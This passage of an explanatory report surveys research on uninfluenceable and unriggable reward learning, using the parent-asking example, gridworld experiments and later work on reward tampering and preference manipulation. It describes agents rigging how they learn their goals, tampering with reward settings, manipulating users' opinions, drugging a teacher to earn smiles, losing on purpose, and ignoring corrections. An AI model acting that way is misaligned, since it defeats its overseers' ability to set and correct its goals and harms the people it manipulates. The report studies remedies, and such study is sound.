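| The starting state settles both, and they always match | 1 | 1 |

Under the first model, the agent learns nothing. The formula draws fresh noise after the start, so the human's actual words give no evidence of what the human would have said. The second model works as intended. Under the third, the agent treats its own coin toss as evidence of what the human wants, and it will toss the coin to avoid the penalty for waiting.

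As before, no data from single runs can distinguish these models, and the first two are even counterfactually equivalent. Armstrong's definition allows for this equivalence, since a process counts as uninfluenceable if it depends only on the starting state in *some* counterfactually equivalent version of the environment.

In the 2018 paper, Armstrong made this systematic by using the deterministic version, where all the chance is in the starting state. A *pure learning process* gives each starting state a weight between 0 and 1, and its estimate after any history is the average weight of the states that are still possible, allowing for their probabilities. The robot's case has four starting states, one for each combination of a human choice and a coin result. The two in which the human would say "tidy" get a weight of 1, and the others get 0. If the human says "tidy", only states with a weight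 of 1 remain, so the estimate becomes 1. If the robot tosses the coin, one state of each kind remains, so the estimate stays at 0.5. Armstrong proved that every deterministic version allows the same pure learning processes.

Choosing between the second model and the third requires knowing the mechanism. This is easy for a coin, since nothing connects the toss to the owner's wishes, but harder when the shortcut is to ask someone else.

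### Asking a parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the child already believes about the parents:

- If they certainly agree but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
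- If their answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child can't favour banking, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

Armstrong's later post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that a process in the second case generally doesn't stay there if the agent can gain extra information. For example, a child who overheard the parents disagreeing would move from the second case to the third.

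Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if some rule assigns reward functions to environments, and the process only averages that rule over the environments the agent still considers possible:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | e) × P(e | h)

where e is an environment. The case of independent parents fails this test. When the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of banking, so the rule must assign banking to every environment where she says it, including the one where the father says "doctor". By the same reasoning about the father, the rule must assign medicine to that environment.

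Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history. With independent parents, the reward function of the uninfluenceable process is 1.5 × banking − 0.5 × medicine if both would say "banker", 1.5 × medicine − 0.5 × banking if both would say "doctor", and 0.5 × banking + 0.5 × medicine if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the reward functions for those two cases average to 1 × banking.

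The two processes also lead to the same best policy, so the uninfluenceable one can have the same faults as the other. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is easy. By the converse theorem, there is an uninfluenceable process under which the agent would do the same.

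A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's plain-language account of the paper, gives a simpler example. If designers fix the agent's goal in advance as making the teacher smile, the agent can't influence that goal, but it has an incentive to drug the teacher. The commenter concludes that this line of mathematics is probably a dead end without further constraints. That seems too harsh, because preventing an agent from influencing its goal is still useful if the goal is good. But the example does show that an agent with an uninfluenceable goal can still have an incentive to manipulate people.

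A worse fault of riggable processes is that they can lead an agent to choose an action that earns less reward under every possible goal. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under either career, and that the child knows she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points from banking is more than the 1 point from medicine, even though asking the father would earn more under either career. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, but that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent do it.

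An agent may be able to rig even a careful process for learning its goal. Armstrong's post describes an agent that has to learn whether people prefer cake or death from two guards, one who always lies and one who never does. The agent could work out which guard is honest, ask that guard and accept the answer. But if it expects to hear "cake" and finds death easier to provide, it can put off asking or force the guard to say "death". An agent that immediately asks a guard at random and accepts the answer can't rig the process, but it will be wrong half the time. The counterfactual version avoids both problems by using what the honest guard would have said if the agent had asked immediately.

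### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a 4 × 3 grid. The father is one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. A banker receives a reward of 10 for collecting the money, a doctor receives 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and every turn subtracts 0.1. A standard agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives each career half the weight. A counterfactual agent has the default policy of walking east to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. Both agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and the researchers ran each test 1,000 times.

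The mother's answer counts as correct here, which gives these results for the best policies:

| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
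| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip because its goal can change only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking a question whose answer it could predict, because staying uncertain lets it count half the value of the money.

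The researchers gave the agents the right probabilities for the parents' answers, and nothing else in the grid was random once those answers were set. The experiments therefore show what counterfactual learning does with a correct model, but they don't test whether an agent could find one. The last two rows show the effect of a mistake in the model. If the answers were really independent but the counterfactual agent assumed that the parents agreed, it would ask the father, who is nearer, and its true reward would fall from 5.0 to 2.45. The father corresponds to the coin here. An agent that could ask only one parent per episode would hear "banker" half the time whether the parents agreed or answered independently, so it would never discover the error.

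### What later work did with the idea

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a similar remedy for an agent that can change its own reward settings. The agent's task is to collect diamonds, but its settings reward rocks until a user corrects them. An ordinary agent would change the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn points. A counterfactual agent works out what the settings would have been if it had gone to the user and stayed there, and so collects diamonds.

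The main alternative is to treat the user's intended goal as a hidden fact and infer it from what the user says and does. Designers must then specify how people's words relate to their wishes, because the agent never observes the wishes. The counterfactual agent only has to predict what the settings would be, which it can learn from experience if the same mechanisms operate under both policies. But from ordinary experience it learns only the average result of the default policy, and what one user would have done on one occasion still depends on the hidden states. Either kind of agent may have a strong enough incentive to gather information that it uses unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user.

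A recommender system can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. To remove this incentive, Ryan Carey and colleagues proposed choosing posts according to what users would have clicked on if their opinions hadn't changed. In the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman show how this can fail, using a game that picks each new player's first opponent. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overvalue maces and buys one, although a cheaper sword is just as good. The match also teaches the player how to use a mace. Because opinion and skill always change together in the data, a model could attribute the purchase to either one. If it attributes the purchase to opinion, it predicts that a player whose opinion hadn't changed would buy the sword, which removes the incentive to manipulate players. If it attributes the purchase to skill,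 it predicts that the player would still buy the mace, so the incentive remains.

The method's designers replied that it removes only the agent's aim of changing the user, not changes that occur as a side effect. This accurately describes what they had proved, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the agent in the second model behaves just as it would if it were trying to manipulate the player.

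*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible goals for an AI system that can change people's preferences. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates this at −100, but once converted, he would rate each further dose of the same influence at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they occur will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The paper's "natural shifts" goal prevents this by rating everything according to the preferences Bob would have had if the system had done nothing.

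The rule can still go wrong. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. If the system did nothing, he would keep his ambition, so the system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, though he is miserable. The rule also prevents the system from helping people to improve their preferences. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight goals either permit undesirable influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. As they write it, the natural-shifts formula uses the probabilities of Bob's preferences under inaction, without updating them on what he actually did. In this report's terms, the formula is interventional, which makes it easier to estimate but less specific to Bob.

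*MONA* (2025) avoids counterfactuals by shortening the agent's horizon. The agent chooses each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, so it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. A short horizon is not always enough. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises a user's satisfaction now but lowers it later.

### Are there values to discover?

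Uninfluenceable learning treats a person's values as a fact that the agent can discover. The discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents* includes the objection that people may construct their deepest values by reflecting over time, in which case those values don't yet exist when the agent starts. An agent whose model assumes they do will learn the wrong values.

One reply was that a person's values are already implicit in the process their brain is running. Several sets of values might fit that process, but some would fit more naturally than others. And if the values appeared only after long reflection, it would be unclear why the person cares now about how the reflection turns out.

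The answer to this reply distinguished narrow values from ambitious ones. Narrow values concern things like having a nice time, staying in control of one's AI systems and reflecting well, and most of them probably exist at the start. Ambitious values concern how the universe should be in the long run, and people may have to reflect before they have coherent ones. A further, practical objection to learning ambitious values at all was that anyone who trusts a process of reflection to produce them could ask it directly what the AI should do.

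Armstrong replied that narrow values are the same in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious ones depend heavily on the details. This suggests using the method for questions like the robot's chores, where most reasonable default policies would produce the same answer.

The deterministic rewriting theorem shows that the mathematics can work, because with all the chance in the starting state, there is always a fact about what the owner would have said. The dispute is about whether that answer would express the owner's values. The starting state includes every accident that would have shaped the answer, such as which article the owner would have happened to read that morning, so the agent could infer the answer perfectly and the owner could still deny that it expressed their values. Armstrong accepts part of this point in *Learning and manipulating learning*, which argues that observable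 facts don't establish preferences until someone assumes a rule connecting the two.

### Choosing the default policy

The default policy is part of that rule, and no amount of data could show which default is right. In the gridworld, the default is to walk east, which makes the mother's word final. If the default were to walk west, the father's word would be final, and in the first test the agent would have to take the stethoscope for 0.9 points instead of the money for 9.9.

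A natural choice of counterfactual is one where the agent does nothing, because an inactive agent can't manipulate anyone. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. An agent told to maximize what someone would have written if nobody had turned it on gains nothing by writing in the envelope. But this works only if someone would have written something, and an owner with no working robot might never decide between tidying and cooking.

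The default could instead be a policy of only asking questions. That would produce more answers, but the designers would have to make sure the questions weren't leading or intrusive.

Any default can also make the agent ignore real corrections. Suppose the robot scratches the floor while tidying and the owner tells it to stop. If the default is to do nothing, the robot would not have scratched the floor and the owner would not have complained, so the complaint doesn't change the robot's goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests letting people replace the learning process, and designing the agent to ignore that possibility when it plans.

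*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) similarly objects that a default policy gives people control only in a world that didn't happen. It proposes tying the reward to other events that the agent can't affect and can't tell apart from the human's real instruction. People then keep actual control, as long as the agent never learns to tell the difference.

Designers can at least test a default by sometimes running it. If the robot waits in a random sample of homes, the designers will learn how often owners ask for tidying, but not what an owner whose robot didn't wait would have said if it had. The further and longer the agent's behaviour departs from the default, the more this answer depends on the model. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a forum post that considers counterfactual preferences as a defence against manipulation, acknowledges that it is not fully clear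 how to define them.
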